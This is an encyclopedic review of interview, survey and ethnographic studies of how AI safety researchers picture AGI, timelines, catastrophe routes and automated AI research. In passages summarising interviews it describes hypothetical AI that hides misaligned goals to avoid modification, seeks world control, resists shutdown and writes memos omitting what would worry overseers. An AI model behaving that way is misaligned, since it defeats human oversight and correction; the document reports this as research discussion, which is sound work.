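# Interview and ethnographic studies of how AI safety researchers imagine artificial general intelligence

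## The people studied and the ideas used to study them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI, and many of its researchers work on severe harm from systems more advanced than today's. Since about 2022, social scientists, AI researchers and writers have studied how people in and around this field picture AGI and how that picture affects their work. They have interviewed these people, spent long periods with them, and closely read their forum posts and their employers' public statements. The literature is small, and parts of it are unfinished.

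Safety researchers who worry about AGI can't examine it yet, so they choose problems based on what they think it will be like, whether they expect it in three years or thirty. A researcher who expects AGI to develop from today's language models has good reason to study how those models work internally. One who expects a quite different design may think that effort wasted and do mathematics instead. Outsiders rarely see this reasoning, because a published paper usually has little room for the guess about the future that made the experiment seem worth running.

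### Who the researchers are

Most of the people in these studies are safety researchers at nonprofits and universities, staff at frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), or machine-learning researchers who don't work on safety.

In practice the groups overlap. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024. Its participants include Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research and Neel Nanda, who ran a team at Google DeepMind that tries to work out what goes on inside AI models. Noah Siegel was both a senior research engineer at Google DeepMind and a doctoral candidate at University College London. Ole Jorgensen joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute after being interviewed. Senior people's affiliations also overlap. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence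 explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the nonprofit GovAI and several universities, and the economist Anton Korinek lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic as affiliations.

This matters whenever a study reports a difference between groups. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical than lab staff about explosive growth in AI. Somebody with Siegel's two affiliations could be counted in either group. For an earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether academic researcher, industry engineer or researcher, or AI safety researcher best described their current work. ("P(doom)" is slang for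 a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) A professor who studies alignment, the part of safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had to choose between academic researcher and AI safety researcher.

Researchers also disagree about where the safety field ends. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation, but people in the field often treat such work as marginal and talk as though safety meant catastrophic risk from future systems. The two philosophers favor the broad definition. If an interview study uses the narrow one and recruits only people who work on future catastrophe, its interviewees will already take advanced AI very seriously,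 so it is unsurprising to find that they do.

### Ideas from the sociology of science

These studies repeatedly use three ideas that sociologists developed to study scientists and their hopes long before anyone interviewed people about AGI.

An epistemic culture is the set of shared practices by which a group of researchers produces and accepts knowledge. In *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, Knorr Cetina arrived at the idea by watching particle physicists and molecular biologists and describing each group from the standpoint of the other. The physicists can't handle the particles they study, which are too small, too fast and mostly too short-lived, so they spend most of an experiment predicting how the detector will behave, testing it and listing its errors. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, two large experiments took data in only four periods of about four months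 each between 1987 and 1990. When something goes wrong, physicists open a study to find out why. When a reaction fails, molecular biologists change the procedure in several ways at once and keep whichever version works, often without ever learning what the trouble was. Knorr Cetina doesn't think this is sloppy. The biologists can point out that attempts to understand a little-known organism soon stall, and that no calculation will correct a badly built piece of DNA, which has to be built again.

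Physicists and biologists also handle disagreement differently. In early 1991 physicists had about 45 rival descriptions of how quarks and gluons are spread inside the proton, and no way to tell which was right. They ran the analysis with as many of them as they could and entered the spread of the results as an error term. In biology, as in sociology, researchers with rival theories tend to split into camps. AI safety researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive and what it will be like. Anyone studying them would want to know whether they mostly treat the spread of their forecasts as a measure of shared ignorance or sort themselves into schools.

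The sociology of expectations is the study of how statements about a technology's future attract money, people and effort in the present. Van Lente's thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), examined a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race for high-definition television. Its central claim is that promises turn into requirements. Suppose, for example, that a team in a company laboratory tells its managers that a new membrane will separate gases at half the usual cost. Nobody can check this yet, but the managers find it plausible enough to fund and write the figure into next year's plan. A competitor hears about the plan and starts its own project. The team now has to deliver the membrane, and rival firms feel they can't ignore it, although no one has learned anything new about membranes.

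Early-stage technology is especially prone to this. Brown and Michael (2003) point out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that a venture with no demonstrated use still has to keep its investors, and expectation supplies the momentum. Van Lente later co-wrote *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), an editorial whose title is now the name of the approach. Scholars in this tradition tend to be wary of big claims. The Expectations Network, in *About the network*, holds that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what follows. That generalisation comes from other fields and doesn't show that people who expect AGI are mistaken, since van Lente's mechanism would work just as well on a promise that comes true.

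Sociotechnical imaginaries are widely shared pictures of the future that are tied to a technology and guide what people do about it. The concept took shape in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a research proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling. In their account, these pictures both describe futures that seem attainable and prescribe which futures people ought to attain. The standard example is nuclear power. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compares the United States with South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control, and its governing idea was "containment". South Korea's was "atoms for development", in which reactors would help build the nation. The contrast extends to liability law. According to *Containing the Atom*, South Korean law in 1975 capped liability for a nuclear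 accident at the equivalent of about 6.2 million US dollars. The government raised the cap twice in later decades, but it remained far below the American total of 10 billion dollars. The two countries also responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

Jasanoff and Kim were writing about nations. Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff* traces how Jasanoff later extended the concept to smaller groups such as corporations and social movements, which lets a sociologist apply it to an AI company. It is harder to apply to many safety researchers, because Jasanoff's 2015 definition refers to "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", and these researchers are preoccupied with a future in which everybody dies. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, still apply the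 concept to people who warn of existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). This seems reasonable, since people can organise their work around a future they fear as thoroughly as around one they hope for, and American "containment" was already partly a picture of something to avoid.

### What each method can observe

With these ideas an investigator knows what to look for. What she actually gets to see depends on her method.

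Most studies in this literature use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but may reorder them, drop some, or follow up on an interesting answer. *Big Picture AI Safety* used a standard list of questions that began by asking whether there will be a human-level AI and what the first one will probably look like. The interviews were meant to draw out ideas too vague or intuitive to fit a survey. An interviewer can keep asking why, which no questionnaire does well, but still learns only what people tell a stranger they believe on a particular day.

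Ethnographers spend long periods among the people they study and record what those people do as well as what they say. Knorr Cetina's work on physicists shows why the difference matters. She writes that physicists asked about the purpose of their work will say it is to catch particles and measure their properties. She doesn't dispute that answer, but someone who stays in the laboratory will see them spend far more time on the detector than on any particle. A single interview could easily have missed this.

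In discourse analysis, the researcher works with public texts and asks the same questions of each, to find out how it frames a subject and the assumptions behind it. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose three manifesto-like texts: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to accelerate; and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. Their questions included who wins and who loses in the future each text describes, and whether the text presents the development of AI as inevitable or as something people can steer. Such texts are easy to get, and anyone can check the researcher's reading against them. But they were written for an audience, so they may leave out an author's private doubts.

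The three kinds of evidence may disagree. A researcher might tell an interviewer that AGI is five years away, yet have just begun a six-year research programme and work for an organisation that says on its website that AGI could come "this century". She may be unsure and hedging, or the website may be old, so the mismatch doesn't necessarily make her a hypocrite.

Investigators usually reduce large amounts of interview material and field notes by coding, which means tagging passages with categories so that they can compare and count themes. Suppose an interviewee says, "I dropped computer vision for interpretability, because I think we've got maybe five years and nothing else I could do would matter as much." A coder might tag this *changed research topic*, *expects AGI within ten years* and *high stakes*. Each tag involves judgement. The speaker never said "AGI", so the second tag depends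 on the rest of the conversation, and another coder might choose *urgency* instead of *high stakes*.

For this reason, in careful studies two people code the same material separately, and the researchers then measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often the coders agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two coders go through 100 passages and each tags 20 of them *high stakes*. Both apply the tag to 12 passages and both leave it off 72, so they agree on 84. Two people who each assigned 20 tags at random would agree on about 68, mostly because neither would tag them. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance (84 − 68 = 16) by the most there could have been (100 − 68 = 32). The result is 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

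Coding interviews can also provide material for a survey. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to worries about AI risk from transcripts of 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had held with AI experts. Field then rewrote the top nine objections as statements for survey respondents to rate.

### What "AGI" means from study to study

In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed with the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". The survey defined AGI as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", regardless of its other abilities. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked instead about "human-level AI", which it defined as a system that can do "roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human". According to Field, the large AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning authors asked when AI would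 exceed human performance, and the median answer in one of them was 2061.

A system could meet either definition of AGI without meeting the other. One that outdid every living physicist and chemist would count as AGI for Field, but it would fail the *Big Picture AI Safety* test if it cost more to run than an office clerk and couldn't do the clerk's job. A system that did nearly all paid mental work cheaply and competently, including research, would pass that test but fail Field's if it never matched the best scientists. Someone could therefore sensibly expect one kind of system in five years and the other in thirty. Field notes that answers to earlier surveys were sensitive to the definition.

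So percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable, even where the questions look alike. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, while many participants in *Big Picture AI Safety* expected the first human-level AI to belong to the same paradigm as the language models of the time, probably scaled up. Some of the gap may come from the definitions, since beating the best scientists is arguably a harder test than doing ordinary work cheaply. Some of it surely comes from who answered. On Field's five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 3.57 on that statement and academics 2.40. There were probably only seven safety researchers, since their averages are all exact sevenths. The published figures aren't enough to separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of who answered.

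## Interviews about AGI and its risks, inside and outside the safety field

Most of the detail about what researchers expected from AGI in the early 2020s comes from two interview projects. Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, more than half of whom had never heard of AI alignment, and spent part of each conversation explaining why it might matter. Gates finished in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and Severin Field later turned objections from the interviews into a survey. Euan McLean interviewed 17 people, most of them safety researchers, who already took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. McLean finished in February 2024, when GPT-4 was still the usual example of an advanced model.

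### What safety experts expected in 2023 and 2024

McLean wanted to collect the opinions that safety researchers share over lunch but rarely write down. FAR AI, a nonprofit that does alignment research, funded the project and published it in May 2024 as *Big Picture AI Safety*. After opening questions about human-level AI and when it would arrive, McLean asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how this would most likely happen and how probable it was. McLean then asked participants to imagine that the safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to say what it had done. The remaining questions covered the most useful research direction, whether it could backfire, and what big mistakes the community had made. McLean wanted participants to answer from their own understanding of the world rather than defer to others. Some disliked the definition of human-level AI and answered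 a question they found more interesting.

The participant list in *Big Picture AI Safety* places one interview in March 2023, four in September and October 2023, and twelve in January and February 2024. Five participants worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Two worked at FAR AI itself, including its chief executive, Adam Gleave. Others included the law professor Gillian Hadfield, Holly Elmore, who campaigned for a pause in AI development, and Ajeya Cotra, who managed grants for technical safety research at the funder Open Philanthropy. McLean looked for seniority and a range of opinions and backgrounds, and also interviewed people who were easy to reach.

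Many topics came up in only some of the interviews, so the counts are minimums. If seven people held a view, the other ten did not necessarily reject it. On several questions, though, participants openly took opposite sides.

| Position | Spoke for it | Spoke against it |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will roughly be a scaled-up language model | 7 | 4 |
| Progress will become extremely fast once AI can do AI research | 4 | 1 |
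| Takeover by a misaligned AI is a credible route to catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| Governments should regulate AI development | 7 | 2 |
| AI development should slow down | 3 | 1 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks is among the best research directions | 6 | 2 |
| Campaigning for a pause is a mistake | 3 | 1 |

The seven who expected something like a language model thought it would still need better training methods, and extra software to let it make and carry out plans. Two of them saw a practical reason to concentrate on language models however likely that outcome was, because researchers can experiment on today's models but not on a design that nobody has invented. Someone who reasons this way could continue the same research even if their forecast changed completely.

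The doubters had several reasons. Gleave pointed out that developers might run out of training data before scaling got them to human level. Daniel Filan, a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, recalled that many people had once expected general intelligence to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because it was the exciting result at the time. He guessed that AGI would differ from language models about as much as language models differ from AlphaGo. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, imagined many networks working together with components still to be invented, and gave a 60–80% chance that deep learning would be the main ingredient.

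Richard Ngo of OpenAI thought the length of a task determined how hard it was for AI. The models of early 2024 could solve a five-minute maths puzzle but were far from being able to write a maths textbook. If that pattern held, he said, a system able to work alone for a month would arrive only after AI had published several theoretical physics papers.

McLean's interviewees also disagreed about how suddenly this would happen. Krueger found it plausible that AI could go from disruptive but manageable to superhuman and out of control in less than a month. Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. McLean referred readers to larger samples for the arrival date. As of April 2024, one AI Impacts survey of machine-learning authors had a median of 2047, and the forecasting site Metaculus had 2031.

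### How catastrophe would come, and what to do about it

Seven participants accepted to some degree a takeover story in which a developer builds a very capable AI agent whose goals differ somewhat from the developer's own. The agent may hide the difference to avoid being modified. It then works out that it could achieve its goals better if it controlled the world. Gleave answered doubts that a program could do this by saying that the AI wouldn't even need to be superintelligent. A thousand cheap copies of somebody like himself, working constantly, would outnumber most academic departments, he said. He thought that a team of perhaps a hundred had built Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment.

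Alex Turner of Google DeepMind thought the story rested on an outdated idea of AI, in which machines follow requests so literally that the results are disastrous. Language models can usually infer what someone wants from a few words. He still thought a takeover was possible, but because a person, or a government such as North Korea's, had asked for one.

Several participants were more worried about slower damage. Most used the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of "existential catastrophe", which includes outcomes that people could survive. Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the open-source group EleutherAI, gave takeover about a 1% chance. She gave about 5% to a permanent concentration of wealth and power, because nothing stops people's income from collapsing once their labour is worth nothing. Hadfield feared that banks, courts and other institutions would come to depend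 on AI systems that don't reliably follow social and legal rules. People would then stop trusting the institutions, as depositors do in a bank run, and the economy might never recover. In Filan's scenario, machines run an economy that barely needs people, and people keep Australia as a kind of wildlife reserve. Two participants who both told McLean that AI could cause an existential catastrophe might therefore have meant very different outcomes.

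Asked how the field might prevent one, eight participants talked about technical solutions, seven about regulation, six about getting AI developers to take safety seriously, and four about a better basic understanding of the problem. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Cotra disagreed about how to inspect a model. Hubinger regarded deception as the main danger. He argued that only mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network, could rule it out, since nobody knew how changes in training affected the odds of getting a deceptive model. Cotra preferred black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour from the outside, and thought they could provide up to 85% of what was needed. Given how soon she expected AGI, she thought there might not be time for the breakthroughs that interpretability would require.

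Participants listed the most complaints when asked about mistakes. Nine thought the field had relied too much on long theoretical arguments, particularly those in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known writer. Eight called the field insular. Their examples included dismissing people who work on bias and discrimination, publishing on its own forums instead of in journals, and ignoring social science. Six criticised its public messaging, and four said that too many people adopted the views of a few leaders without thinking for themselves. Five thought the world would probably be better off without OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, although concern about safety had helped to inspire all three. Filan compared this to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

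### Who was missing

McLean approached several people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but none was available, and nobody with similar views took part. MIRI had done much of the field's early theoretical work and was among the most pessimistic organisations about the field's prospects, so participants were often criticising people who had no chance to answer. Hubinger defended MIRI's choice of methods, saying that there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on when it did that work. But he added that by February 2024 the best work was all empirical, a view that a committed theorist would be unlikely to share.

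After McLean posted the results online, one reader objected that the sample leaned heavily towards AI companies, Open Philanthropy and groups close to it. The reader thought people there tend to be more optimistic than those at MIRI and similar organisations, and more inclined to treat safety as a technical problem. Another reader answered that McLean had explicitly warned that the sample might not be representative. McLean had done so, and had also said that everyone approached accepted existential risk from AI to some degree, but the warning doesn't correct the counts. If the group had included three or four MIRI researchers, more participants would almost certainly have accepted the takeover story, and more would have disputed the complaint about theory.

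A third reader noticed that the complaints seem to come from two camps. One wants the field to be less theoretical, less insular and less extreme. The other wants it to be more independent of AI companies and more active in politics. This division describes the complaints well, but some people fit both camps. Gleave, for example, disliked long abstract arguments and wanted alliances with AI ethicists, but he also wanted more safety researchers outside the companies and more willingness to criticise them.

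*Alignment and safety challenges in a superintelligent AI landscape*, Jõemaa's master's thesis at the University of Tartu in Estonia, is another small study, with participants further from the centre of the field. Between February and April 2025, Jõemaa interviewed five members of online alignment communities, two from a Slack group and three from Reddit. Only one was a researcher, working independently. The others were an AI student, a software developer, someone who built AI products for companies and a person with no professional connection to AI, so the interviews provide little evidence about safety researchers as a group. Jõemaa compared these interviews with five YouTube interviews of well-known scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

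All five community members thought existing safety rules were inadequate. The independent researcher gave alignment a 20–25% chance of success at current levels of investment, and another participant said fifty-fifty but admitted having no evidence. One participant brought up who should control an aligned AI, which Jõemaa hadn't planned to ask about. He distrusted companies and trusted intelligence agencies even less. The comparison with the scientists is loose because the YouTube interviewers had asked their own questions, some of them two years earlier.

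### Ninety-seven machine-learning researchers hear the arguments

The interviews changed McLean's mind about research that simply improves people's understanding of AI. It had seemed risky because it might help companies build powerful systems sooner, but the participants convinced McLean that it does more good than harm. In Gates's project, by contrast, the interviewer did most of the persuading.

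Gates was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. The project's website, *Interviews*, reports 97 interviews from February and March 2022. Gates recruited 92 of the participants by emailing randomly chosen people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates estimated that usually fewer than 5% of those emailed accepted, and suspected that those who did were unusually sociable, keen to help or glad of the payment. The invitation mentioned the benefits and risks of AI but not AI safety. About two-thirds of the participants worked only in academia, and doctoral students were the largest group.

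Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. After some general questions, Gates gave a short speech about the progress of AI since 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet showed what deep learning could do with images. Gates said that if the field kept getting money, talent and better hardware, researchers might eventually build systems able to replace all current human jobs. Gates then asked whether this would ever happen, and when.

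Gates then presented two arguments for concern, both about an imaginary AI chief executive, and asked whether the participant found each one valid. In the alignment argument, the owner tells the AI to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people and avoid side effects. Nobody knows how to turn such wishes into a mathematical objective, so a highly intelligent system might pursue something slightly different from what its designers meant, with dangerous results. In what Gates called the argument from instrumental incentives, the AI notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down, which gives it a reason to prevent the shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. If it needs human approval for a plan, it might write a one-page memo that leaves out whatever would worry the reader.

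Three-quarters of the participants said at some point that AGI would arrive. Of these, 32% gave a date within 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said more than 200, and 28% gave a very wide range, with some people giving more than one answer. About a quarter of all 97 participants mentioned a date within 50 years. The 22% who said that AGI would never come mostly couldn't see how current methods would lead there. They were judging the AI of early 2022, when Gates's example of an impressive system was GPT-3.

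Seventy-six percent of participants had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment. Participants were divided on both arguments. Many of those who rejected the alignment argument expected engineers to solve such problems during normal development, or thought that testing would catch them before anyone released a dangerous system. Others said that designers would choose a better objective, or that alignment needn't be perfect. Some observed that people are misaligned with each other too, and that society copes. Against the second argument, participants mostly said that nobody would design an objective with such consequences, or that human overseers or other AI systems would step in. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI.

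The figures for agreement are less firm than they look. Gates's team counted 55 of the 97 interviewees as accepting the alignment argument, including anyone who ever called it valid, but 58 said at some point that it was invalid. At least 18 people must have said both within an hour. One person, who knew what the study was about, did most of the tagging, and Gates checked only some of it.

People who accepted either argument were quite likely to expect AGI. *Interviews* reports a weaker link in the other direction, since many people who expected AGI still rejected the arguments. This makes sense because someone who believes AGI will never be built has little reason to worry about what it would do, whereas someone who expects it in 2060 may trust the engineers of that time to handle the risks. The numbers can't establish which belief came first. A participant might have become worried about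 AI and then started to take AGI more seriously, or might just have been inclined to agree with the interviewer.

### Interviewing as persuasion

Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), one of the two places where Gates worked, advertised a talk about the project. The announcement, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, described the project's purpose as finding out how AI researchers see the benefits and risks of their work. Gates was open about a second purpose, outreach. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) released the first 11 transcripts and recommended them to anyone who wanted to do outreach to AI researchers. In the accompanying notes, which are largely about technique, Gates compared the work to therapy, in which the relationship between two people affects how open they are to change. Gates thought it had helped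 to be friendly, to know the subject and to have a Stanford position. Gates also warned young activists against treating established scientists as easily influenced recruits.

At the end of July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed the 86 participants who hadn't already agreed to the release of their transcripts. Eighty-two replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take a new action at work.

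Gates had no comparison group, which an experiment in persuasion would normally include. Nobody can tell how many participants would have become more interested in AI risk anyway, during a spring when AI was improving quickly. Gates could have talked to half of them about another subject, such as computer chips, and then asked everyone the same questions in July. The answers may also have been biased because participants were replying to a friendly person who had paid for their time and was asking whether the conversation had mattered.

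It also isn't clear that a "lasting effect" meant more concern about AI, because participants weren't asked which way their beliefs had moved. Of those who had accepted the alignment argument in the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some of the latter group may have accepted the argument later, and others may have remembered an enjoyable argument that left them more confident in their objections.

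During the interviews, 13 people expressed some interest in doing alignment research, usually on condition that they could learn more or find a specific problem to work on. When asked later about their work, none of them reported a new action. The 12 people who did report one had all either said no to alignment research or given Gates's team no usable answer. This is odd, but with numbers this small it could be chance. It is also easy to tell a pleasant interviewer that you might be interested, so the figure of 13 is probably a poor guide to how many would have changed fields.

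Gates's wish to persuade also affected which questions Gates asked each interviewee. To spare people frustration, Gates tended not to ask sceptics whether they would work on alignment, and only 55 of the 97 interviewees gave a usable answer. Nobody who flatly denied that AGI would happen showed interest in alignment research, but about three-quarters of that group didn't answer, often because Gates hadn't asked them.

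Gates's arguments during the call couldn't change whether somebody had already heard of AI alignment, so the 76% and 41% figures are fairly reliable for this sample. The objections are also useful because they were researchers' immediate responses to a specific argument. The dates researchers gave for AGI are less reliable because they followed a speech about rapid progress. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI wouldn't happen, nine also gave a date for it, and in the four cases that Gates's team checked, the date came later in the conversation.

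### From objections to a survey

The nine statements that Field drew from 42 of these interviews stay fairly close to what participants said. Participants had told Gates that people would supervise an advanced AI and intervene if necessary, and the survey includes the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Participants had also said that designers wouldn't give an AI objectives that lead to trouble, and a related statement is that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives". Some statements are favourable to safety research, such as the statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents rated the statements on a five-point scale, where 5 meant strong agreement.

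This conversion loses some information. An engineer who thinks off-switches will work in nearly every realistic case might disagree with the statement because of the word "always", and would then appear worried. The list also depends on Gates's choice of arguments. The interviewees were responding to a case about an AI chief executive, and they might have raised other objections if the opening example had been different.

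Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those invited had written NeurIPS papers, about 100 were doctoral students, and around 20 were Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from ERA, a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Field reports that the sample was 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry staff, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. Those percentages fit a total of 86 people, so about 25 respondents probably did not state an occupation.

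According to Field, the answers show two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Agreement that we can switch future systems off averaged 3.4 among respondents who wanted AGI soon, but only 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it.

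These outlooks are patterns of correlation between statements. Field didn't sort respondents into two camps, and many wouldn't have fitted into either one. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. This is reasonable, since a person can think that the danger gets too much publicity and still want somebody to work on it.

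Field's other main finding is that many respondents were unfamiliar with concepts from the safety literature. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term covers Gates's second argument, that agents with very different goals would find some of the same things useful, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) and 33% for the alignment problem. According to the survey's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

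Respondents who knew these ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be partly right, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and the safety researchers in the sample know the terms and are also worried. Some of the correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and so accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

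If ignorance were the main cause, explaining the arguments should change minds. Field tested this in a way that Gates hadn't. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were a piece by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on the alignment problem, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of how soon AGI might arrive, and Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies. The fourth, an ordinary magazine article about preventing misuse of AI, didn't mention AGI or existential risk and served as a baseline. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little for Field to conclude that the texts had any effect, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

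Reading for a few minutes is a much weaker treatment than talking for an hour with a well-informed interviewer who can answer objections, so this doesn't show that Gates's conversations failed to persuade anyone. Field also asked for an immediate rating, while Gates asked a yes-or-no question months later. Someone who had kept thinking about the interview without changing her opinion could honestly have answered yes to Gates's question.

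## Interviews about AI systems that do AI research

Four of McLean's participants expected progress to become extremely fast once AI could do AI research. I. J. Good had described the idea in the 1960s. A machine that is good enough at designing machines builds a better designer, which then builds a better one still. If each round goes faster than the last and the process no longer needs people, the result is an intelligence explosion. The process would start with research automation, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, so it also raises a question for staff at AI companies about their own jobs.

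Three interview studies have asked researchers how they expect the automation of AI research to go. In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports on interviews with eight researchers from companies, universities and open-source projects. Severin Field interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for a paper published with colleagues in March 2026. The first two studies were mostly about which tasks AI could take over and what would hold it back. Field also asked about risk, secrecy and regulation.

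Field found participants in three ways. Seven were found through Google Scholar searches that turned up their papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. Eight came from 2024 workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, on topics such as self-improving models and AI that writes code. The other ten came through professional contacts and snowball sampling, in which participants recommend others. Field asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Many of the professional contacts came from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that also funded the study.

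Seven participants worked at frontier labs (defined in this study as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and four used to work at one. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students. Two worked at other big technology companies, one had founded a startup, and two worked at nonprofits. Even the academics had probably thought about self-improving AI more than most of their colleagues, since Field had looked for people who published on it or attended workshops about it.

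For the interviews, Field defined research automation as AI that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", keeping the wording loose to avoid suggesting a particular scenario. The coding assistants of 2025 arguably already met this definition, while a stricter one that the paper cites requires AI able to replace any remote research worker at a leading company. One lab researcher complained that people treat research automation as something that will suddenly start working one day, when it is already happening gradually.

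### From faster coding to full automation

Seventeen participants described much the same sequence. AI first becomes very good at programming, which gives it most of the skills it needs to do AI research, since so much of that research is programming. Field and colleagues divide the sequence into three stages. In the first, AI tools speed researchers up, but people still have to check the work. In the second, AI handles parts of a project alone while people set its direction. In the third, AI runs complete research cycles, choosing an experiment, carrying it out and using the result to choose the next.

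The border between the first two stages is vague. The paper illustrates both with remarks by the same lab researcher, who expected a coding assistant to make programming five times faster in the remark used for the first stage and three to five times faster in the one used for the second. The third stage is easier to recognise. The essay *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, August 2026) describes it as the point at which results improve when people stop overseeing the work. Caution would then make a company's results worse, and a professor at a Chinese university told Field that companies would try to remove people "by all means".

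Some of the agreement may come from shared reading. Field asked participants whether they had read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario in which AI begins 2027 doing research tasks under human direction and ends the year improving itself faster than anyone can follow. Field summarised the scenario for those who didn't know it.

Participants disagreed much more about what happens after full automation. All but two were willing to talk about an intelligence explosion as its natural consequence, but they differed on how soon it would come and how fast it would be. In the essay, Field separates their disagreement about whether AI could keep improving itself past human level from their disagreement about whether that would be good. An optimist could believe in the explosion and expect people to keep setting the goals and enjoy faster science and better medicine.

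When asked what would change their minds, several participants mentioned the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes successfully half the time. In 2025 the best systems had a time horizon of one to two hours on software tasks. One lab researcher assumed that this would double every four months and estimated that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away. At that pace, five doublings would take 20 months and raise the horizon to 32 to 64 hours by the spring of 2027.

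Others wanted to see particular achievements. The professor in China would be impressed by 10,000 lines of code without an error, because an AI that could write them could rewrite much of PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build their models. A nonprofit researcher suggested an AI that trained a small language model by itself, even if it often failed. A researcher at a big technology company cared more about whether AI could tell good research ideas from bad ones in a field it hadn't been trained on.

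### What could slow it down

Sixteen of the 25 transcripts mention something that could slow or block research automation. Computing power comes up in 11 and training data in five. One lab researcher thought self-improvement couldn't start below a certain threshold, and suggested testing for it by checking whether the model can rank its own answers. A model that can't do this needs people to judge which attempts were good, so it can't improve faster than they can judge.

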